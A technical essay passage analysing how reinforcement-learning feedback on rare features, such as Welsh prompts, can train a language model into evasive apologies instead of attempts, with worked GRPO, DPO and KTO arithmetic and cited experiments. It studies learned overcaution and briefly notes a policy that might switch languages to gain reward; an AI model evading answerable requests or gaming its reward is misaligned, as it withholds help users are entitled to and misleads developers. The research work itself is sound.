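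If a developer used such scores against a fixed pass mark, answers in less common languages would receive fewer penalties than answers in common ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to switch languages to get a higher reward. But they translated the prompt and answer together, so it isn't clear which one raises the score. A bonus that depends only on the prompt would cancel out in GRPO. The languages they tested also have far more text online than Welsh, so the trend may not extend to it.

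It is unclear why the results for AAL and for whole languages point in opposite directions. The reward models may have scored the rule-based AAL as if it were English with mistakes, whereas the translations were polished text. The reward model's training probably matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that a reward model built on Qwen scored most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English, and suggests that this reflects the mix of languages in their pretraining.

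Results for single words are also inconsistent. Christian and colleagues found that common English words generally scored higher than rare ones, even for the question about the worst thing ever, where seven of the ten models showed a significant effect. But when Yang scored tokens one at a time with a similar question, those found only in dialect text scored higher than those found only in standard English. A developer therefore can't assume that unfamiliar text scores badly and has to measure how the reward model in use scores it.

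### Chance

Some uncommon features will collect penalties even if nothing about them attracts any. Suppose training penalises 30% of samples at random, and the data contain 50,000 features that occur $n$ times each. The chance that all $n$ samples with a given feature draw a penalty is $0.3^n$, so the expected number of features with nothing but penalties is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.3^{\,n}$$

| Times each feature occurs | Expected number penalised every time |
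|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 405 |
| 8 | 3.3 |
| 400 | effectively 0 |

About 405 of the features that occur four times would be penalized every time, and another 3,780 would be penalized three times out of four, which is still well above average. For a feature that occurs 400 times, the chance of being penalized every time is about one in $10^{209}$. The counts also depend heavily on the overall penalty rate. At 10%, only five of the features that occur four times would be penalized every time, and at 50%, 3,125 would.

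This calculation assumes that penalties fall independently and that different features' records are unrelated, but real features overlap. Four prompts from one Welsh plumber might share a language, a surname, a village, a brand of boiler and a habit of writing without capitals. If all four prompts are penalized, so are all those features. Suppose the 50,000 features come in 1,000 bundles of 50 that always appear together. The expected number of features penalized every time is still 405, but they now come in about eight bundles. The typical variation around that number rises from about 20 features to about 140, so one dataset may contain far more of them than another.

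Correlated raters raise the expected number itself. Suppose half the raters penalise 50% of what they see and the other half penalise 10%, so that the average is still 30%. If a different rater, picked at random, judges each of the four samples, the answer remains 405. If one rater judges all four, it becomes

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{0.5^4 + 0.1^4}{2} = 1{,}565$$

which is nearly four times as many.

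One person may judge all four samples if the prompts are in Welsh, because a developer has to send them to someone who reads Welsh, and there may be only one such person on the team. With thumbs ratings, the four prompts that mention Siôn may all come from a user named Siôn, who then rates all four responses. This would rarely happen with random assignment. According to the blog post *right now chatgpt is multilingual but monocultural but its learning your values*, OpenAI aligned InstructGPT with the judgements of about 40 contractors. If they had shared the work equally and at random, the chance of the same contractor receiving all four samples would have been one in 64,000.

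Comparisons and GRPO change the figure in the other direction. Neither can penalise every answer to a prompt, so if the samples include all the answers, no feature of the prompt alone can be penalised every time. A feature of the answer, such as being in Welsh, can still lose every comparison. If 50,000 such features each appear in four comparisons, always in only one of the two answers, and each result is a coin toss, 3,125 of them would lose all four.

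The effect of chance shrinks as a feature becomes more common, but the effects of the other causes do not. If only chance were at work, about 95% of features that occur 400 times would have a penalty rate between 25% and 35%. If one harsh rater judged all 400 samples of a feature, that feature's penalty rate would stay near 50% however much data the developer collected, and statistical tests could detect the difference.

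## How a penalty turns into avoidance

Penalties can cluster on Welsh prompts without making the policy evade them. If training penalises every answer to a prompt equally, including apologies, the expected update is zero. The policy learns avoidance only if training treats evasive answers differently from attempts.

### Equal penalties cancel out

Suppose every answer to a prompt $x$ earns the reward $-c$, there is no baseline, and the training is on-policy, which means that it uses fresh answers from the current policy. The expected update is then proportional to

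$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] &= -c\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\\ &= -c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0\end{aligned}$$

The result holds for a penalty of any size, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are.

Single updates are another matter. Suppose the policy has only three answers to the Welsh kettle question: an attempt A with probability 0.6, a different attempt B with probability 0.3, and an evasive answer E, the apology, with probability 0.1. Each answer has an adjustable number $z$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $\pi(y) = e^{z_y}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. If the policy samples answer $y$ and receives a reward of −1, an update with step size 1 changes the logits by

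$$\Delta z_y = -(1-\pi(y)), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\pi(i)\ \text{ for every other answer } i$$

When the policy samples A, its logit falls by 0.4, while B's rises by 0.3 and E's by 0.1. Here are the probabilities after one penalty, for each answer the policy might have sampled:

| Sampled answer | Chance of sampling it | A afterwards | B afterwards | E afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
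| B | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The average final value of E, weighted by the chance of each row, is 0.099, almost where it started. The small difference comes from the large step size. Penalties rarely hit E, but each one cuts it sharply, which offsets the small gains E makes when the policy samples A.

Real models apply the softmax to one token at a time, and their answers share parameters. In the example, answers affect one another only by competing for probability. This simplification makes the example easy to follow but leaves out some of the effects described later.

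### What upsets the balance

One cause is chance, because a training run that includes the prompt only once applies the update from one row of the table, not the average. Six runs in ten would make the model slightly more evasive, and one in ten would almost eliminate the apology. Larger batches bring each update closer to the average, but even a batch of eight answers has a 43% chance of containing no E.

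Old data can upset the balance much more. Suppose a developer has stored answers from an earlier round, two-thirds of them A and one-third B, all with a thumbs-down. None of them is an apology (E), so nothing pushes E down. If training repeats the plain penalty on these answers, ten average updates with step size 1 raise E from 0.10 to 0.90. With fresh samples, E would also have been penalized as it became more common.

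Stored penalties favour whatever is missing from the data, in proportion to how likely it already is, and that isn't always evasion. If the policy could also make a third attempt C with probability 0.2, and C was missing too, C's logit would at first rise twice as fast as E's.

Avoidance arises most directly when an evasive answer gets a smaller penalty than the attempts. Suppose the attempts A and B earn −1 and the evasive answer E earns 0. The expected change in each logit is $\pi(i)\,(r_i - \bar r)$, where $\pi(i)$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward, here −0.9. The changes are −0.06 for A, −0.03 for B and +0.09 for E. E's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.11 after one average update, 0.58 after ten and 0.86 after fifteen. Its logit rises at every step because its reward stays above the average until the policy always gives E.

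Even if E earned −0.9 instead of 0, the expected changes would have the same signs and be one-tenth as large. Training could therefore favor an apology just because raters dislike it slightly less than a failed attempt.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift towards apologising. With rewards of −1, −1 and 0, the ideal policy apologises 23% of the time if the coefficient $\beta$ is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. When all three answers get the same reward, the ideal policy is the reference model at any $\beta$.

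### The same prompt under PPO, GRPO, DPO and KTO

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight answers that all score −1, because every advantage is zero. If one of the eight is an apology that scores 0, the average is −0.875, and Deng and colleagues' formula for groups with two reward levels gives the apology an advantage of +2.65 and each attempt −0.38. For a group of five A answers, two B answers and one E answer, a single update would change the probabilities of A, B and E to 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16.

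The advantages would be the same if the apology had earned −0.99, since GRPO normalizes away the size of the gap. An apology's advantage is also largest when apologies are uncommon. With four in the group, each would get only +1. In this example no group can lower E, since a group without an apology has no effect.

If PPO's value network correctly predicts −1 when every answer earns −1, the advantages are zero. If it instead predicts 0, perhaps because it has seen few such prompts, every answer gets an advantage of −1, and sampling A once moves the policy to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, as in the first row of the table. (With smaller steps, PPO's clipping would stop lowering A's probability once it fell below 0.48.) But this error in the baseline is the same for every answer, so it cancels on average, adding noise without favouring evasion.

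An exception arises because PPO usually calculates advantages partly from the value network's predictions midway through an answer, and errors in those predictions can differ between answers. Suppose every finished answer earns −1, but the network predicts −0.4 after the opening words of an apology and −1 after the opening words of an attempt. Its prediction for the prompt is the weighted average of the two, −0.94. In the extreme case where PPO relies only on the next prediction, opening with an apology gets an advantage of +0.54 and opening with an attempt gets −0.06. The rest of the apology then gets a penalty of 0.6, but that penalty applies to the words after the opening, not to the choice to apologise. The bias disappears once the value network learns what apologies to this prompt earn.

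The effect of DPO depends on which answers the developer has paired. If raters preferred E to A, the first update raises E's logit and lowers A's by the same amount. With $\beta = 1$ and step size 1, the probabilities of A, B and E become 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, so B also becomes more likely even though it isn't in the pair. If raters instead preferred A to B, E's probability falls to 0.08. A comparison between two attempts can therefore make evasion less likely, even if the rater thought both attempts were poor.

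If only A gets a thumbs-down, $\beta = 1$ and undesirable answers have a weight of 1, KTO's push is initially a quarter of the plain penalty. The first update then gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The push fades as A's score drops well below the reference point, so KTO wouldn't keep up that speed all the way to 0.90, as in the stored-data example. It still has the same weakness if the data contain rejected attempts and no apologies.

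| Method and feedback | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GRPO, eight answers that all earn −1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GRPO, one E at 0 among seven attempts at −1 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| PPO, one sampled A, baseline too high by 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| DPO, E preferred to A | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| DPO, A preferred to B | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| KTO, thumbs-down on A | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

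The rows show directions better than speeds, because developers use different step sizes and values of $\beta$ for each method.

### When apologising scores better than failing

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest experiment to the three-answer example. It trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on factual questions, with the aim of getting them to admit ignorance instead of inventing facts. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention such as "I don't know" 0. For comparison, it also trained models with a binary reward, which gave abstentions −1 as well.

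Before training, the Llama model abstained on about 15% of the factual questions in CRAG when it had no retrieved documents. After training with the binary reward it never abstained, and with the three-level reward it abstained 45% of the time. The three-level reward reduced wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while correct answers fell only slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%.

With the binary reward, every response in a group of only wrong answers and abstentions gets −1, so nothing changes. In a group with a correct answer, abstentions fall below the average and become less likely. With the three-level reward, abstentions score above the average whenever the group has no correct answer. Wei and colleagues observed that the share of abstentions rose throughout training in those groups and fell in groups that had a correct answer.

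But one correct answer doesn't always discourage abstention. By the same GRPO formula, in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.33, the abstention +0.90 and each wrong answer −0.54. An abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the wrong answers in its group outnumber the correct ones.

This matters when a policy can sometimes answer well. Suppose it answers a Welsh question correctly 3% of the time, fails 87% of the time and apologises the other 10%. With these rewards, ten average updates of the plain policy gradient give 18% correct answers, 18% failures and 64% apologies. Apologies increase more than correct answers because the policy samples them more often at the start, so the early updates raise their probability more. Their share grows only while the average reward is negative, which ends at about the tenth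 update. After that, correct answers would gradually replace apologies, provided that training continues and the policy keeps sampling correct answers. If training stopped at the tenth update, the policy would mostly apologise, even though correct answers get a higher reward.

The results on MuSiQue, a set of harder, multi-step questions, are consistent with this. Without retrieved documents, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 7.9% to 3.6% under the three-level reward, and it abstained on about 91% of questions. Under the binary reward, its accuracy rose to 13.2%. Some of the answers withheld under the three-level reward would therefore have been right, although some of the extra correct answers under the binary reward may have been lucky guesses.

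Wei and colleagues intended the models to abstain, and they argue that the abstentions mostly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. They also didn't select their questions for a rare feature. The experiment is good evidence that a modest advantage in reward can make evasion much more common, but not evidence of accidental conditioning.

### The squeezing effect

Often, training doesn't reward the evasive answer and only makes some attempt at answering less likely. The lost probability moves to other answers. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that in a simple classifier with a softmax output, much of the probability taken from a penalised label goes to whichever other label was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

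A single update with the classifier's input features held fixed provably makes the penalised label less likely and the most likely of the other labels more likely. The remaining labels all become more likely by the same amount if the distribution over labels is flat, but they can all become less likely if one label dominates.

The three-answer example shows a mild version of this. When training penalises E, B falls from 0.30 to 0.26 although nobody penalised it, because A gains the probability that E lost and some of B's too. In the logit formula, each unpenalised answer's logit rises by its current probability, so the most likely answer, A, gets the biggest rise.

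In an illustration with 50 labels, Ren and Sutherland began with a model that favoured labels 5 to 11, with label 11 the most likely. When they pushed down label 11, most of its probability moved to labels 6, 9 and 10. When they pushed down label 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, label 11 rose sharply and all the others fell, including 6, 9 and 10. Penalising a label the model would almost never have produced therefore had a large effect on the probabilities of the other labels.

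A variation on the kettle example shows how this might favour an apology. Attempts at Welsh can fail in many ways, while apologies tend to use a stock phrase. Suppose 900 different attempts have a probability of 0.001 each and one standard apology has 0.1. The policy still makes an attempt nine times out of ten, but the apology is the most likely single answer. Penalising one attempt, with step size 1, raises the apology's probability from 0.100 to 0.109. The penalised attempt had a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all of that gain comes from the other 899. The effect would build up if training reused stored attempts, but with fresh samples and equal penalties the apology would be penalised too and the effect would cancel.

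The example treats the model as choosing between whole answers, but a real model generates one token at a time. It may give the first word of a Welsh answer a high probability and spread its uncertainty over later words, in which case the apology's first token wouldn't be the most likely one. The example shows that squeezing could produce avoidance, but establishing that it does so in a particular model would require checking that model's token probabilities.

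Ren and Sutherland also tested language models: Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected answers, rewordings of both, and answers to other questions.

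During DPO, the probabilities of nearly all these responses fell. To find out what had become more likely, the researchers recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For a 100-token answer, that would mean the typical probability of the most likely token rose from about 0.32 to 0.53.

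This is good evidence that the models became more confident in their first choices. But the models predicted each top token from the preceding words of the preferred answer, not from their own text, so the top tokens don't form an answer that a model would have written. Ren and Sutherland connect the effect with repetitive output, but don't report whether refusals became more common.

Pairing a rejected answer with a preferred one doesn't remove the problem. While both answers share the same preceding text, the pushes on the other tokens cancel, as in the DPO updates in the three-answer example. Once the answers diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different texts, so the downward push on the rejected answer's tokens has no matching upward push in the same context. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate at these later tokens.

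They also weakened squeezing by training a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down something very unlikely. After four passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose this model's answers over those of an ordinarily trained one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 60%.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, looked for the same shift in probability using the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 responses from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, then chose five correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving the model's most likely response out of both sets. DPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted response also became more likely. A single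 arithmetic question is weak evidence, but it does show that a response can become more likely without any feedback on it.

Squeezing should be milder in on-policy training, because a policy mostly samples answers that are already fairly likely, but it may not disappear. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, where the training answers change at every iteration and the strength of the update varies between tokens. *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, argues that squeezing in GRPO can make the policy's answers less varied, so that it stops finding alternative solutions. For a Welsh question, that would mean fewer chances to find the 3% of answers that are good.

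### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing explains why unrelated answers can lose probability, but it doesn't fully explain likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer itself becomes less likely during training. DPO can't cause displacement in the three-answer example, because raising the preferred answer's logit and lowering another always makes the preferred answer more likely. Displacement is possible in a language model because similar answers share parameters.

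Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-token replies. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the model to give the preferred reply, then used DPO to make it prefer that reply to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the replies that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

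One explanation involves the tokens' output vectors, which help determine how likely each token is. Direct preference optimization (DPO) moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are alike, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred reply. Other tokens whose vectors point that way become more likely. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

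This account and the squeezing effect differ on where the probability goes. "No" was already the most likely reply in OLMo, yet its probability still collapsed. Ren and Sutherland's guarantee covers only a negative push alone, in a classifier with fixed features, so it doesn't apply when the features change too. Jian and colleagues state a theorem that when the preferred answer's probability falls, it flows mainly to the most likely answer, but this can't apply when the preferred answer was itself the most likely. An answer's starting probability helps predict whether it will gain, but isn't enough on its own.

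In the experiment most relevant to avoidance, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, but the training had the opposite effect. They generated two answers to each prompt from each model and preferred refusals to compliance. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. On the training prompts, DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

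Both models already refused most of the requests before this training, so for more than 70% of the prompts, training compared two refusals. Training the models to prefer one polite refusal over a very similar one lowered the probability of both, and some of that probability moved to harmful answers. The models had generated the rejected answers themselves, so those answers weren't especially unlikely at the start. This makes squeezing caused by penalizing very unlikely answers a less natural explanation.

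Training that makes attempted answers less likely won't necessarily lead to refusals. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal, refusal rates fell again. The prompts were unsafe requests and the models were small, so this doesn't settle whether comparing two similar attempts at a Welsh question would make apologies more common, as symmetry might suggest.

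Training on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, as measured from the models' internal states, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. The amount of negative feedback therefore can't explain the result by itself, and the similarity between the rejected and preferred answers also mattered.

### Penalising the good parts of a bad answer

GRPO has a related problem, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Deng and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question they sampled eight answers, kept the question if some were right and some wrong, and made a single GRPO update. They checked how much more likely the update had made the correct answers, then reset the model before the next question.

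Some correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. Removing the negative advantages usually made the gains much larger. The worst affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many of the primes below 30 are odd. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and gave a total of 8 instead of 9. Penalising the whole answer also penalised the correct steps it shared with good answers.

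A Welsh answer with one mistranslated word has the same problem. Most of its tokens could also appear in a good Welsh answer, while an apology contains few of them. Penalizing the flawed answer might therefore make a good attempt less likely and leave the chance of an apology relatively unchanged. This is an inference from results in mathematics, and Deng and colleagues didn't measure refusals.

They also found exceptions, questions whose correct answers gained more with the negative advantages than without them. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that seemed to hurt correct answers worked better than keeping all the negative advantages or removing them all. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 36.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.9% with ordinary GRPO.

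### Limiting the push on unlikely answers

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) proposes limiting how hard DPO pushes down a rejected answer once that answer is already unlikely. When Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH with ordinary DPO, the average log-probability fell by 26.4 for rejected answers, 11.9 for preferred answers and more than 24 for unrelated answers, while it rose by 5.9 for the model's top choices. The gap between preferred and rejected answers, which DPO uses to measure success, grew by 14.5, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen steady improvement.

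The Gate-DPO method multiplies the rejected answer's score by a number between 0 and 1. This number is close to 1 while the answer is reasonably likely and drops when the geometric mean of its token probabilities falls below about 0.1. With this change, the preferred answers gained 1.2 instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated answers fell by only 1.4. The gap grew by 8.5, which was less than without the change.

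The size of the problem varied so much between models that results from one are a poor guide to another. On the same data, the preferred answers fell by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, although both have about 7 billion parameters. In LLaMA-7B trained on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers rose by 1.1 without any gating.

Mouiche and Bahi also tested Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy, training on the rejected answers before DPO. It didn't help Pythia-410M, whose preferred answers fell by 12.2. Ren and Sutherland reported their win rates for a larger Qwen model, so both results may be right. Gate-DPO's answer quality has been tested on only 30 prompts, with language models as judges, and Mouiche and Bahi list the balance between safety and helpfulness as future work.

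It is hard to predict what will replace a penalised answer from the negative update alone. In these experiments, probability shifted to abstentions, harmful answers, the model's existing first choice or unrelated words, depending on the rewards, the data and the model. To predict that a policy will start apologising in Welsh, a researcher would need to know what reward apologies receive, how likely they already are, whether they appear in the training data, and how similar the rejected attempts are to the good ones.

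## Whether rarity makes the effect stronger or weaker

One objection to this account is that a rare prompt gets few updates, so training should hardly change how the model answers it. If one prompt in a thousand is in Welsh and a run uses 30,000 prompts once each, only 30 of them are in Welsh. In the three-answer example where an apology earned 0 and a failed attempt −1, the apology's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.11 after one average update and to 0.86 after fifteen. If the prompts run out after one or two updates, that probability stays close to its starting value.

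Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a formula for DPO that makes the same point. To a first approximation, one step changes an answer's score $s$ by

$$\Delta s(x,y) \;\approx\; 2\alpha\,\big[P(x,y) - P_\theta(x,y)\big]\;p(x,y)\,\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}\Big)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $P$ is the chance that raters prefer $y$ to the answer shown with it, and $P_\theta$ is the same chance as implied by the policy's current scores. $p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and answer occur together in the data. All else being equal, a combination that occurs a tenth as often moves a tenth as far.

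The objection seems right about how avoidance starts, because at the same penalty rate, the prompts containing a rarer feature together push the model less toward avoiding it. But rarity can also make avoidance more persistent and harder to notice. Researchers have measured how the usual training algorithm treats rare words and how preference training carries over between languages. The points below about counterexamples, lost attempts and the KL penalty rest on argument and arithmetic.

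### Few counterexamples

One reply to the objection is that a model needs fewer updates to learn to avoid a rare feature, because the data contain few counterexamples. If almost every Welsh answer contains a fault, the model can barely distinguish a penalty for the fault from a penalty for Welsh. Suppose each answer with a given feature has a 70% chance of being penalized. If the feature occurs four times, there is a 24% chance that every answer with it is penalized. If it occurs 20 times, the chance is below 0.1%.

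However, common prompts can supply some of the missing counterexamples. For example, suppose a simple reward model scores an answer as $aF + bW$, where $F$ is 1 if the answer contains a certain fault and $W$ is 1 if it is in Welsh. Faulty answers should score −1 and sound ones 0, and both weights start at zero. If the data consist of four faulty Welsh answers, gradient descent on the squared error lowers both weights equally, to −0.5, so a sound Welsh answer scores −0.5. If the data also include 400 English answers with the same fault, $a$ falls towards −1 so quickly that $b$, the score of a sound Welsh answer, never gets below about −0.01.

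This works only if the model can recognise the fault in Welsh. If it can't, $F$ is 0 for every Welsh answer, and $b$ accounts for all the penalties. When raters penalise seven Welsh answers in ten, $b$ settles at −0.7, and good Welsh answers lose as much as bad ones. Training on ten times as many Welsh answers wouldn't change that unless the model learned to recognise the fault from them. A real reward model has to learn its own features, so the example shows when the problem could arise but is little evidence of how often it does.

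A shortage of counterexamples also doesn't resolve the objection about the size of the change. The average change per Welsh prompt depends on the penalty rate, which can be the same for 30 prompts as for 30,000.

### What Adam does to small gradients

A more technical reply concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Most developers instead use a version of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. It divides each step by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been:

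$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad |\Delta\theta| = \eta\,\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}}$$

The gradient is $g$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages, and are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The formula leaves out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all of a parameter's gradients were ten times smaller, Adam would still move it just as far.

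Adam therefore moves a rarely updated parameter further for each gradient it receives. Suppose a parameter gets a gradient only from Welsh prompts, about once in 1,000 steps. Adam moves it at that step and for some steps afterwards, because $m$ decays gradually. The table shows the total movement from one such gradient after a long quiet period, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$. For comparison, Adam moves a parameter that gets an equal gradient at every step by $1{,}000\,\eta$ over 1,000 steps.

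| Optimiser and parameter | Movement from one Welsh gradient | Share of the steady parameter's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | proportional to the gradient | 0.1% |
| Adam, Welsh-only parameter, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $5.8\,\eta$ | 0.6% |
| Adam, Welsh-only parameter, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $32\,\eta$ | 3.2% |
| Adam, parameter shared with other prompts | about $\eta$ | 0.1% |

Even in the most favourable row, the rare parameter moves much less than the common one. The higher value of $\beta_2$ is the default in PyTorch, but *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) lists 0.95 for LLaMA 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Qwen 2.5, so the smaller advantage may be more typical. Optimisers with a longer memory can behave differently. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*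 (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) proposes one whose memory grows during training, along with variants meant to cope better with sparse gradients.

Experiments show that Adam helps with rare words. Kingma and Ba trained a simple classifier on film reviews, using the 10,000 most frequent words as features, most of which are absent from any one review. Adam learned as fast as AdaGrad, an older method suited to such data, and both learned much faster than gradient descent with momentum. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) that with gradient descent, a model's predictions improve more slowly for infrequent words than for frequent ones. Word frequency made less difference with Adam.

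In both experiments, a rare word has some parameters largely to itself, either a weight in the classifier or an output vector in a language model. A rare kind of prompt usually has no such parameters. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, and about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient at every step. If the same is true when the prompts are more varied, common prompts determine $v$ for nearly every parameter, and the table's last row applies to a Welsh prompt. The most likely exception is an unusual name with a token of its own. In a model that keeps separate input and output vectors, that token's input vector gets no gradient unless the name is in the batch.

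Small learning rates also support the objection. Models usually run on weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about 99% of the weights stayed the same in BF16 from one step to the next. Trainers normally keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up until they change the BF16 value. For a typical weight of 0.01, this takes about 13 steps in the same direction. If the trainer stores only BF16 weights, the small updates are lost. A common prompt that pushes a weight the same way over many steps can change its BF16 value by itself, but an isolated Welsh prompt usually can't unless other prompts push the weight the same way.

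Some evidence suggests that Adam's rescaling matters less in reward training than elsewhere. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming with automatic rewards. Plain gradient descent did about as well as AdamW, the common variant of Adam. For Qwen3-8B, average scores on six benchmarks were 55.8 and 55.6 with short answers, and 70.0 and 69.5 with longer ones. The standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ across parameters was also about 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning, so Adam had less variation to correct. This is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests, because Adam responds to relative differences and the values of $\sqrt{v}$ were lower overall in reward training.

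On the other side, AdamW changed about 9% of Qwen3-8B's parameters, while plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise erase. This is the best support for the reply in reward training, but it concerns small gradients in general, and the experiments did not compare how much the answers to rare and common prompts changed. Adam probably gives rare names with their own tokens somewhat larger updates, but there is little reason to expect the same for rare languages or topics.

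### The hot stove effect

Avoidance can also preserve itself by keeping the learner from getting evidence against it, as with the pigeons that stopped pecking in the red light. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

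Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0. A learner tries it once and tries again only if the first result was good. Half of all learners stop with an estimate of −1. The other half average two results and end at 1 or 0 with equal probability. The mean estimate over all learners is −0.25, which is biased downward because only learners with a good first result get a second one that can correct their estimate.

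A language model rarely gives up an option completely, because its probabilities seldom reach zero. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who merely choose an option less often when they think it is worse. If the unlucky learners in the example try again half the time, the mean estimate is −0.125, so the bias shrinks but remains.

This reply depends on rarity more than the others do. Suppose the training data contain 20 Welsh prompts and the policy gives eight answers to each, making 160 answers per pass through the data. The last column gives the attempts for a feature with 20,000 prompts.

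| Evasion rate | Welsh attempts per pass | Chance of no Welsh attempt | Attempts with 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | almost 0 | 16,000 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 20% | 1,600 |
| 99.9% | 0.16 | 85% | 160 |

If 30% of the attempts are good, a policy that evades 99.9% of the time produces a good Welsh answer about once in 21 passes, while the same evasion rate on the common feature yields about 48 good answers per pass. For example, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained their models for two passes in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*.

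Recovery is possible. Under GRPO, one good answer that beats seven equal apologies gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone apology got among seven failures. But recovery depends on chance, so two runs that differ only in their random samples could end up behaving quite differently in Welsh. Denrell and March also find that slower learning weakens the bias, because an early bad result then does less to stop further tries. The small learning rates used in reward training should therefore help, although they also slow the recovery of a policy that has already reached 99.9%.

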